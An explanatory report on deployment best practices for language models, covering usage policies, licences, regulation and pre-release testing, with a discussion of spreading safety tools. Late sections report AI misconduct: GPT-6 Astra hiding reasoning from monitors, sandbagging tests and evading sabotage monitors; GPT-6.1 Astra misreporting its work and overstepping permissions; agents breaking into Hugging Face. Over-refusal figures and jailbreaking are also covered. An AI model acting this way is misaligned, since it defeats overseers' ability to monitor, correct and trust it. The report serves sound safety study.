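# Best practices for deploying language models, and whether spreading the tools that apply them reduces risk

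## How language models are deployed and the proposal to spread deployment tools

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text, such as answers, essays, translations and working code. Deploying a model means making it available for use. Organisations that develop models and offer them to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, are called providers. Providers know that some people will try to use a model for fraud, hacking or worse, and over the years they have developed practices to limit the harm. They publish rules on use, test models before release, check who gets access, screen requests and answers with software, monitor accounts and ban offenders.

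In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, suggested spreading tools that make these practices easier to apply. He thought such tools would help more organisations deploy models responsibly and would add little risk. Whether he is right depends a good deal on who runs the model and how they got it.

Take a small firm that wants to sell a tutoring chatbot for school mathematics. It has six staff, no model of its own and nobody whose job is safety. The firm is a deployer, which means anyone who runs a model or builds a service on it for users. (A provider that runs its own chat app is a deployer as well.)

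### Three routes to the user

The firm could send its pupils to a provider's finished product, such as a chat website or phone app. It could build its own website and send each pupil's question to a model on the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. Or it could download the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model answers, and run the model on machines it owns or rents. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, distinguishes seven levels of access. The most important difference between levels is whether the weights leave the provider's control.

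| | Finished product | API | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider can see | Conversations and the accounts behind them | Requests and answers for a limited time, unless the customer has an exemption | Nothing directly |
| What the provider can change | The model, its filters and the app itself | The model and the provider's own filters | Future versions, which users may ignore |
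| What the provider can stop | A user's account or the whole product | A customer's access or the whole model | Nothing that somebody has already downloaded |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists seven powers that a provider has when it hosts its own model: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, detecting unusual activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. A provider that offers a finished product has all seven and also designs the user interface.

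When a firm builds a product on a provider's API, the two companies share the work. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days and uses them to enforce its rules. The logs may include what customers send, what the model returns and the labels that OpenAI's classifiers attach. If a pupil asks the maths tutor how to break into the school's network, OpenAI can find the exchange, but identifying the pupil is harder because every pupil's questions arrive under the firm's account. OpenAI therefore encourages firms to send a safety identifier, a code for each user, which also lets it give them more useful feedback about violations. The firm controls the sign-up page and the age limit, and the provider can only intervene in either by cutting off the firm's access.

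Some customers get more privacy through Zero Data Retention, an arrangement that OpenAI must approve. OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request, and the customer becomes responsible for making sure that its users follow the rules. Automated checks then look at each exchange alone, but harmful intentions often become clear only across several exchanges, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), as when somebody repeatedly probes the safeguards or spreads a job over many accounts. To address this, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses software to search for patterns across a customer's stored exchanges and passes only the category and severity of an alert back to OpenAI. Under every arrangement, OpenAI keeps images for human review if a classifier flags them as possible child sexual abuse material.

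A firm that downloads a model's weights can run its copy without any contact with the developer, who gets no logs and cannot cut off access or recall the model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual bad actors, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, a motivated person can still get a copy from anyone who kept one. A provider can fix an API model for all its customers at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Licence terms don't make up for this lack of control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly put to military uses that its licence prohibited.

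Safeguards trained into a model's weights can also be lost. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a little further training on harmful examples can undo this. Ordinary, harmless training data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. If the tutoring firm retrained its model only on algebra lessons, for example, the model might become easier to talk into answering harmful requests.

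Open weights can be a reasonable choice despite their risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, lists five properties that distinguish downloadable models. Broader access, easier customisation and the ability to run the model locally are advantages. A school that isn't allowed to send children's data to another company, for example, might have no option but to run a model locally. The other two properties are drawbacks, because the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor use.

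A developer can also offer the same model in more than one way. Alibaba releases the weights of its Qwen models and also sells access to Qwen on its own cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses this arrangement as its main reference case. The tutoring firm could pay for the hosted version, which runs on Alibaba's computers, or run the weights itself. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. It gave vetted security partners access first, then offered wider access and an API, and released the full weights last, after it had finished its safety evaluations.

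### Safeguards, tools and two kinds of risk

A safeguard is any measure that makes harmful use of a deployed model, or harmful behaviour by the model itself, less likely or less damaging. For the tutoring firm, it might be a filter on answers about self-harm or a limit of a hundred questions a day. A deployment tool is a program, model, written policy or service that helps a deployer apply a safeguard. Even a free tool protects nobody if the deployer doesn't use it. For example, a downloadable classifier would let the firm's six people set up the self-harm filter within a week, without first collecting and labelling thousands of examples.

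Misuse is deliberate, as when a stranger signs up as a pupil and has an AI tutor write phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords. Safeguards also deal with harm that involves no misuse, such as the tutor unexpectedly giving a child a frightening answer.

Capabilities risk is the risk that something adds by speeding up the development of powerful AI or by spreading powerful AI to more actors. A method that halves the cost of training a model carries some of this risk. A classifier that recognises phishing emails seems to carry almost none, although its data and testing software could in principle help somebody build a better model.

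How much a deployment tool can add depends on which of the three routes a deployer uses. On the API, the provider's own safeguards already protect the tutoring firm's website. If the firm runs downloaded weights, it loses those safeguards. Identity checks and monitoring can then take place only at the sites that host models and at the deployers themselves, which Tse and colleagues describe as the main remaining levers. The firm's six people must do work for which a large provider employs whole teams, so they would clearly benefit from help.

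One tool available to deployers is the guard model, a downloadable model that labels requests and answers as allowed or not. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has the weights can trivially switch it off. They still recommend guard models, arguing that these prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated actors and give other deployers a starting point for their own safety systems. The admission is credible because Z.AI releases open-weight models itself and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how easily people get around the protections. The benefits are plausible, but the framework includes no figures for them.

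### Cottier's proposal

Cottier came to deployment tools by studying how language models spread from one organisation to another. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises a series of posts in which Cottier traced the spread of models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020. Diffusion here means that an actor acquires an existing product of AI research, whether a trained model, the code for training one, a dataset or an algorithm. The owner may publish the product, or others may rebuild it from scratch or match it by modestly improving a known method.

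Meta released OPT-175B, a replica of GPT-3 of roughly equal quality, 23 months after GPT-3 was published, and researchers still needed Meta's approval to download it. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was free for anyone to download immediately, and estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the means to run a GPT-3-like model independently. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. The proposal therefore matters to far more deployers now than when Cottier made it.

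Cottier was concerned about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Diffusion could bring it sooner because even the leading developer gains from what others publish. Research is too broad for one laboratory to make every discovery first. Diffusion also helps rivals catch up, and developers in a close race are less willing to do the extra work of making a system safe. Finally, each additional actor with a powerful system might misuse it or lose control of it.

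Cottier then offered two explicit guesses. The first was that, under the publication norms of the time, diffusion would speed up capabilities overall, because more people were working to improve and apply AI than to scrutinise it or align it (make it act as people intend). The second was that AI would generally help attackers more than defenders, because using AI to detect and neutralise a harm seems harder than using it to cause one.

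Both guesses are open to challenge. Cottier acknowledged that diffusion lets outsiders with modest resources examine the leading companies and do their own alignment research. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can inspect open-weight models, adapt them and run them on their own machines to look for security flaws. In their account, the net effect on risk depends on whether defenders adapt faster than capabilities improve and attackers gain access. The answer varies by technology and over time, so a general intuition about offence can't settle it.

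If every product of research were equally dangerous, the two guesses would amount to a case for secrecy. Cottier didn't think the best strategy was to stop diffusion altogether, even if somebody could. The alternative was differential diffusion: limiting the spread of products that do net harm while increasing the spread of those that do net good. The idea is a relative of differential technology development, the principle of influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that some of them reduce the risks from others. Cottier wanted more research on how to spread products that support responsible AI development without significantly raising risk, and offered an example: "tools that make it easier to apply best practices for deploying models". (Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs had issued a joint statement on such best practices earlier that year.)

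Cottier did not test the example, and left open which products to spread and how to spread them safely. Cottier's more developed recommendations mostly concern limiting what spreads, such as by keeping large new datasets private and discussing with top developers how to disclose fewer key insights. In a summary for Rethink Priorities, Cottier also warns that many of the conclusions rest on logical argument and intuition, without much hard evidence. The example is therefore best read as a hypothesis from someone who had thought hard about how AI spreads but had not yet looked closely at deployment tools.

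### What the proposal depends on

For the hypothesis to be right, five claims have to hold.

1. The practices work. If a provider with a full view of its own traffic can't stop people from writing phishing emails, then handing its methods to the tutoring firm achieves little.

2. The tools carry the practices to other deployers. Much of what a provider does depends on its position. It sees the traffic of many customers and may notice the same person at work in several places. The firm can download a classifier, but it can't download that view.

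3. Other deployers use the tools. Somebody at the firm has to know that the tool exists, fit it to a chatbot for children, pay for the extra computing and leave it switched on after the first parent complains that it blocked a question about the area of a circle.

4. Misuse falls overall. The stranger whom the tutor turns away may go to another chatbot with weaker safeguards, a movement known as displacement. Running a model costs far less than developing one, by Cottier's estimates, so there will be other chatbots. Technical skill isn't much of a barrier either: as Tse and colleagues describe, one capable team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and re-release it for ordinary users to download.

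5. The tools do not advance capabilities much. Software is not harmless by default. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), Cottier counted open-source tools for large-scale training among the main things that sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models. Deployment tools do a different job, but they may make a product easier to sell, and money from sales can pay for the next model.

The claims about practices, tools, uptake and overall misuse all have to be true, because if any one is false, the benefit can disappear. The claim about capabilities is different because it concerns the proposal's downside, and a large enough drop in misuse could justify a small downside.

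How much deployment tools reduce risk depends on who is deploying the model. A firm that builds on an API already has the provider's safeguards, so it gains the least from adding its own. A well-meaning firm that runs downloaded weights has the most to gain. Someone who downloads weights to write phishing emails is also a deployer, but won't install a filter however easy it is to use.

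## Usage policies and the codes that set out good practice

The best practices Cottier had in mind came from Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which sold access to their own models. The companies called their joint statement of June 2022 preliminary and addressed it to any organisation that develops or deploys large language models. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) sets out the statement under three headings.

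### The 2022 joint statement

Under "Prohibit misuse", the companies recommended publishing rules against causing material harm through, for example, spam, fraud or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The rules should name areas of use that need extra scrutiny and forbid unsuitable high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics like race. Providers should then build systems to enforce the rules. The companies suggested rate limits, content filters, monitoring for unusual activity and approval of each customer's application before it goes live.

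"Mitigate unintentional harm" covers the harm models cause when nobody is trying to abuse them. It calls for evaluating a model thoroughly, reducing bias in its training text and training it on human feedback. Because some faults will remain, providers should also document known weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code, and give safety advice for particular uses.

The last heading, "Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders", is more about people than software. Providers should build diverse teams, seek outside opinions, publish what they learn about safety and misuse, and treat the workers who review model outputs decently, for instance by letting them opt out of a task.

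Anthropic, Google and Microsoft gave supportive quotations, as did John Bansemer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, also welcomed the statement but wanted academics and civil society to help write more detailed norms. The statement did need more detail, since it recommends rate limits without suggesting a rate, and evaluation without specifying what result should stop a release.

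The three companies acknowledged that their principles came from serving models through an API, but hoped they would also be useful for other kinds of release. Many of them are useful to the tutoring firm that runs downloaded weights. The firm can publish rules for pupils, cap the number of questions, filter answers and monitor its own traffic. It can also test the model, record the faults it finds, consult teachers and tell other firms what went wrong.

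The firm can't choose the text the model learned from, or improve conditions for the people who labelled the developer's data. It has the weights, so it could train the model on human feedback, but six people may not have the money and skill to do so. Approving applications makes little sense for a firm whose only customers are pupils, though a cloud company that hosts open-weight models for other businesses could do it.

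The developer of those weights, by contrast, can clean the training text and document weaknesses, but the deployer has to do all the enforcement under "Prohibit misuse", and if the deployer is a fraudster, nobody does it.

OpenAI soon dropped one of the recommended measures, even for its API. According to the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), the company stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, less than five months after the joint statement, and stopped requiring them to register applications in November. It switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. A narrower approval requirement applies from November 20, 2026, when a business needs OpenAI's permission before giving third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. The tutoring firm doesn't need permission because it only builds a feature on top of a model.

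### How a usage policy works

A usage policy starts with prohibited uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid uses such as fraud, malware, child sexual abuse material and help with terrorism. Some bans protect the provider as well as the public. For example, OpenAI doesn't let customers train competing models on its models' outputs, on the grounds that the new model can gain the capabilities without the safeguards. That is a real concern about diffusion, and the ban also benefits OpenAI's business.

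Other uses are allowed with extra care. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven high-risk areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment, in which a qualified person must review a model's recommendation and have the authority to change it. The person affected must also know that AI was involved. These requirements apply if a school uses the tutoring firm's chatbot to grade essays that decide who graduates, but not if the chatbot marks a practice quiz. Some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, need no human review where the law permits.

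Anthropic also places duties on firms that build on its models. A public-facing chatbot must tell users that they are talking to an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Products for children must meet additional guidelines. Anyone who builds an agent, a model that takes actions through software tools, is responsible for what the agent does. Anthropic can't easily inspect every customer's website, so it relies partly on customers to carry out these duties.

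Providers differ in how much proof they require before penalizing a user. Anthropic may warn users or slow, suspend or end their access even if it only suspects a violation. Google sends a notice once it has confirmed a violation, and after repeated violations it may remove the user's access to its AI products or restrict their whole Google account, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Users of OpenAI and Google can appeal.

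Developers can make exceptions to their usage policies. OpenAI grants them case by case to selected partners, Anthropic may tailor restrictions in contracts with governments, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* allows exceptions for education, art and science or where the public benefit is large enough. A deployer who copies one of these policies does not get the developer's case-by-case decisions about how to apply it.

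### From a rule to a test

OpenAI forbids "political campaigning" in one line of a long list. In its ordinary sense, the term is too broad to enforce as written because it covers harmless requests, such as an intern asking for help with a candidate's travel budget. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* therefore defines it as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

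A reviewer has to establish that the material takes a side, openly or by implication, and that somebody is mass-producing it, tailoring it to groups of voters or automating its delivery. For example, OpenAI allows a campaign worker to ask for a short speech about bus fares, because a person will deliver it. It forbids the worker from asking for twelve versions to email to voters in twelve neighbourhoods, even if a human checks every email first.

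The difficult cases lie between these two. OpenAI gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled", so a reviewer must decide whether three versions are too many. Implied advocacy is also hard to identify, because a leaflet praising a new bus line may ordinarily be public information but become campaign material in the month before the mayor stands for re-election.

Purpose is even harder to judge, because a speech and an email can contain the same words. If the worker asks for one version a day for twelve days, each request looks like speechwriting. A classifier can probably recognise political advocacy in a single exchange, but whether this use is allowed depends mainly on what happens across exchanges and how the text is used afterwards.

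Anthropic has set different limits and has changed them more than once. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) banned campaign advocacy and lobbying outright. The *Usage policy update* of August 2025 narrowed the ban to deception and voter targeting. Digital Trends' *You can argue with Claude, but don’t be a bully, says Anthropic* reported that in November 2026 the company also lifted its broad ban on personalised campaign targeting, which had hindered work such as nonprofits writing voting information in several languages. Anthropic still forbids using deception or personal data to target voters.

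An honest campaign can therefore get tailored emails from Claude, Anthropic's model, but not from ChatGPT. Neither company is obviously wrong. OpenAI wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, while Anthropic decided that its old rule blocked too much useful work. But their disagreement complicates spreading best practices, since there is no single practice here to spread. A tool with one provider's rules built in would apply that provider's choices for every deployer who used it, so deployers need to be able to edit the rules.

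### What a licence can enforce

Developers of open-weight models sometimes release them under similar rules. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) makes the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* part of the contract. Meta forbids fraud, malware, spam, weapons development, military use and the removal of safety measures, and requires deployers to tell their users about known dangers of their systems. As written, these terms are about as strict as the rules for a hosted model.

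Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaks the rules, and that person must then delete the model. But Meta first has to find out about the violation, for which it provides a reporting email address, and it then relies on the offender to delete the model. If the offender refuses, Meta can go to court in California. The prospect of a lawsuit may worry a company with a reputation and money to lose, but it won't worry an anonymous phisher.

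Google used to take a similar approach with its open-weight Gemma models. Under the *Gemma Terms of Use*, anyone who passes on a copy must bind the next user to the same restrictions, and Google reserves the right to restrict improper use "remotely or otherwise". Google could do this on its own servers, but it has no obvious way to enforce the clause on a copy that runs offline on somebody's laptop.

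Google dropped the restrictions for its newest version, releasing it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no rules about what the model may be used for (*Gemma 4*, 2026). But people who use Gemma 4 through Google's API still have to follow Google's prohibited use policy, according to a reply to Dawid_M in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

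The table applies each set of terms to the campaign emails, assuming that they are honest.

| Terms | Tailored campaign emails | How the company learns of a breach | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted | Forbidden | Automated and human monitoring | Restrict or end access |
| Anthropic, hosted | Allowed, unless personal data is used for targeting | Its own detection and monitoring | Warn, slow down, suspend or end access |
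| Google, hosted | No specific ban | Automated systems and human review | Restrict the AI product or the Google account |
| Meta, Llama 4 weights | No specific ban | Mainly reports from other people | End the licence, demand deletion, sue |
| Google, Gemma 4 weights | Allowed | There are no use rules to breach | Nothing about use |

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that fewer than 650,000 had a licence. About 12% of the licensed models restricted how people could use them, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source terms. Software can detect that a project includes a restricted model, but it is much worse at detecting what the project uses the model for. McDuff and colleagues want better tools for this, such as watermarks that would let a developer trace an output back to its model. They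 describe adherence tools as "severely lacking", a criticism that is more persuasive because they support restrictive licences.

Restrictions also disappear as models move from one project to the next. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from 1.6 million models into 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where an application adopted a model, the application's developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Some probably never read the licence. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype program that can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. Correct licences would inform honest deployers of the rules, but wouldn't help anyone detect when a dishonest deployer breaks them.

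### From advice to law

Publishing usage rules was recommended but voluntary in 2022, and is now a legal duty for some developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on those models documentation that includes the acceptable use policy. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk", meaning that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

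Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Its examples of suitable measures include filtering requests and answers, releasing a model in stages, and offering other actors tools to reduce the model's risks. The last measure is close to Cottier's suggestion, but it concerns only the most capable models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026).

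California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they deploy a new model of this kind, they must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

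Federal guidance in the United States is still voluntary. In 2024, the standards agency NIST released a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which advises developers to hold back a model until they have the risk of misuse under control, then to look for misuse after deployment and respond to it. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the White House has also written a voluntary framework for vetting models before release but has no plans to publish it. Only a select group of companies may read the framework, so small deployers can't learn from it.

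The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is public and voluntary. Six AI companies signed it, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). During deployment, they are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes three further layers: an internal team that checks whether these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or test method.

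The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Business Standard reports that they are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for making their systems safer. The companies therefore still have to work out much of what the accord will require.

Almost all of these measures apply to companies that develop models, and the strictest apply only to the largest. The tutoring firm could run downloaded weights, and neither the California law nor the accord would apply to it. If it adopts good practice, it will mostly be by choice or because a customer such as a school insists.

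### How far companies keep their commitments

An earlier set of promises gives some idea of what voluntary commitments achieve. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't publish what it did.

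The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed last, scored 13.3%. Cohere, which had helped write the 2022 joint statement, scored only about 43%. AI21 Labs wasn't among the signatories.

Companies were much better at publishing rules than at showing that somebody enforces them. Every company except Apple stated which uses of its model were inappropriate. Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse; even OpenAI did not. To get credit, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority.

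Companies scored worst on security for model weights, with 11 getting zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because with 11 companies at zero and none at full marks, the average can't exceed 21%. Some of the zeros may reflect sensible secrecy, since detailed descriptions of security measures can help attackers.

The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was only 34.4%. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for this low score, because a reward only works if people know about it. Wang and colleagues connect the result to earlier research by Longpre and colleagues, who found that company policies can discourage independent testing. OpenAI's usage policy still prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who probes its safeguards without permission could lose access.

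The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on carrying out safety commitments, scored 74.4% on average, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The advice may have helped, but the members include the richest and most closely watched AI developers, which would probably have scored well without it. Companies that signed in the first round also scored higher than those that signed two months later (69.0% against 44.6%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments.

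The study therefore can't show how much the promises changed behaviour, and its evidence predates the EU's enforcement powers, the California law and the 2026 accord. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies making such commitments in future publish what they did to meet them, perhaps after six months, in a form that outsiders can verify. The accord partly meets this recommendation by bringing in outside auditors, but they report to a committee of the company's own board.

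## Testing before release and deciding who gets access

A provider forbids certain uses of its model in a usage policy, but it still has to find out whether the model can do those things, train it to decline, and decide who may use it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes policy, training, testing and enforcement as layers of protection that cover a model's whole life. The layers depend on each other. For example, a rule against malware gives testers something to test for.

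OpenAI took two closely related models through this process in September 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions on September 3, and on September 28 it announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

Testers look for dangerous abilities by giving a model tasks in areas such as hacking or biology. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI compares the results with set thresholds and doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

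GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that it scored 100% on one hacking test, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. Testers would need a harder test than ExploitBench to measure any further improvement on it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests when it realised that the model might cross the Critical threshold.

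Developers train models to decline harmful requests by rewarding them for refusing or for offering something safer. They also have to reward helpful answers to harmless requests on the same subjects, or the model may learn to refuse any question that mentions a virus. Developers vary widely in how well they manage this. In appliedscientific's *RefusalBench*, a test that uses biology research prompts, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous requests, but the share of harmless requests they refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The test's main score is the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

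OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without refusing more harmless ones. OpenAI also trained it to decline a wider range of requests that could serve either honest or harmful ends when they come from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Next, testers called red-teamers attack the safeguards. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or staging a request so that the model gives an answer it would normally refuse. OpenAI had staff and outsiders try to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra, and fixed weaknesses they found. It also retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran automated attacks.

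Automated attacks may now test a model's safeguards as well as a large group of people can. Anthropic pays outsiders who find serious jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of matching the hundreds of people in that programme with an internal method. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. In October it said it had met the goal, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but if the result is right, a provider can test every new version of its safeguards without waiting for outsiders to attack it.

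Providers publish much of what they learn in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, safety tests and known faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty and the model's safety as an agent, among other things. It also discloses that in pilot tests in which the model operated software on a screen, it wrote detailed instructions in an Excel spreadsheet for making mustard gas, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* recounts. Such behaviour was rare or absent when testers used only text. Anthropic concluded that its standard training probably works less well when a model operates software this way.

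OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in GPT-6 Astra that matters to anyone planning to supervise an agent mainly by reading its reasoning. The model is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks.

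### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that a board committee can delay a release until the company resolves any safety concerns.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a model does what people intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was better at finishing long tasks without help. But it sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. If a school asked an agent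 with these faults to tidy a shared folder, the agent might log in to a teacher's account to finish the job and leave that out of its report.

Anews' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off between keeping an agent within its task and making it persistent enough to get past obstacles. News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model, and NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported only a delay. Both accounts are partly true, because OpenAI hoped to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. For the later GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports tests of whether agents bypass restrictions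 or mislead users about obstacles.

The case shows that internal tests can stop a release that a company wants. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when it usually presents new products. But it was under unusual pressure. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, it had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. It's harder to know what OpenAI would do with a borderline model under less pressure, since the company itself decides when a risk is "sufficiently" small.

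Anthropic has also kept a lot of discretion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, praised Anthropic's tests but urged the company to reverse its retreat from commitments to pause development. It also wanted Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi notes that senior people at Anthropic can still veto big advances in capability, but reads the policy as a plan that the company may change at any time.

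### What the tests miss

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on November 13, 2026, gives advice on how to design, run and report safety tests. It draws on the company's own experience, so it is closer to a practitioner's guide than an experiment. It concludes that two common shortcuts, counting refusals and testing single prompts, can make a model look safer than it is.

Anthropic recommends measuring both harmful answers and needless refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score very well on a test that counts refusals, but it would also turn away a pupil in crisis who needs sympathy and a way to reach human help, which Anthropic counts as a failure. In cybersecurity, a model should explain how to defend a network but withhold instructions for attacking one.

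Testing with single prompts misses harm that builds up over a conversation. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from Anthropic in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. If the tested model gives an inappropriate answer at any point, it fails the whole conversation.

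That rule makes a big difference to the scores. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports that, in an earlier set of tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk. If a conversation contained ten such messages and the model had the same independent chance of failing on each, it would answer all ten appropriately only 87% of the time (0.986 to the tenth power). A person who deliberately escalates could make a failure more likely than that.

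Other researchers have built tests of this kind for crime. In *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with law enforcement and policy experts to simulate romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft.

Testing with longer conversations doesn't solve every problem. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that results can change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open questions or reorder the answers. A model may have seen the test questions during training. Developers often use another model to grade the answers, and the grader may approve a harmful answer because it comes with a warning. Testing can also be dangerous, because developers sometimes switch off safeguards to see how a model behaves without them. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running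 many tests that gave models internet access.

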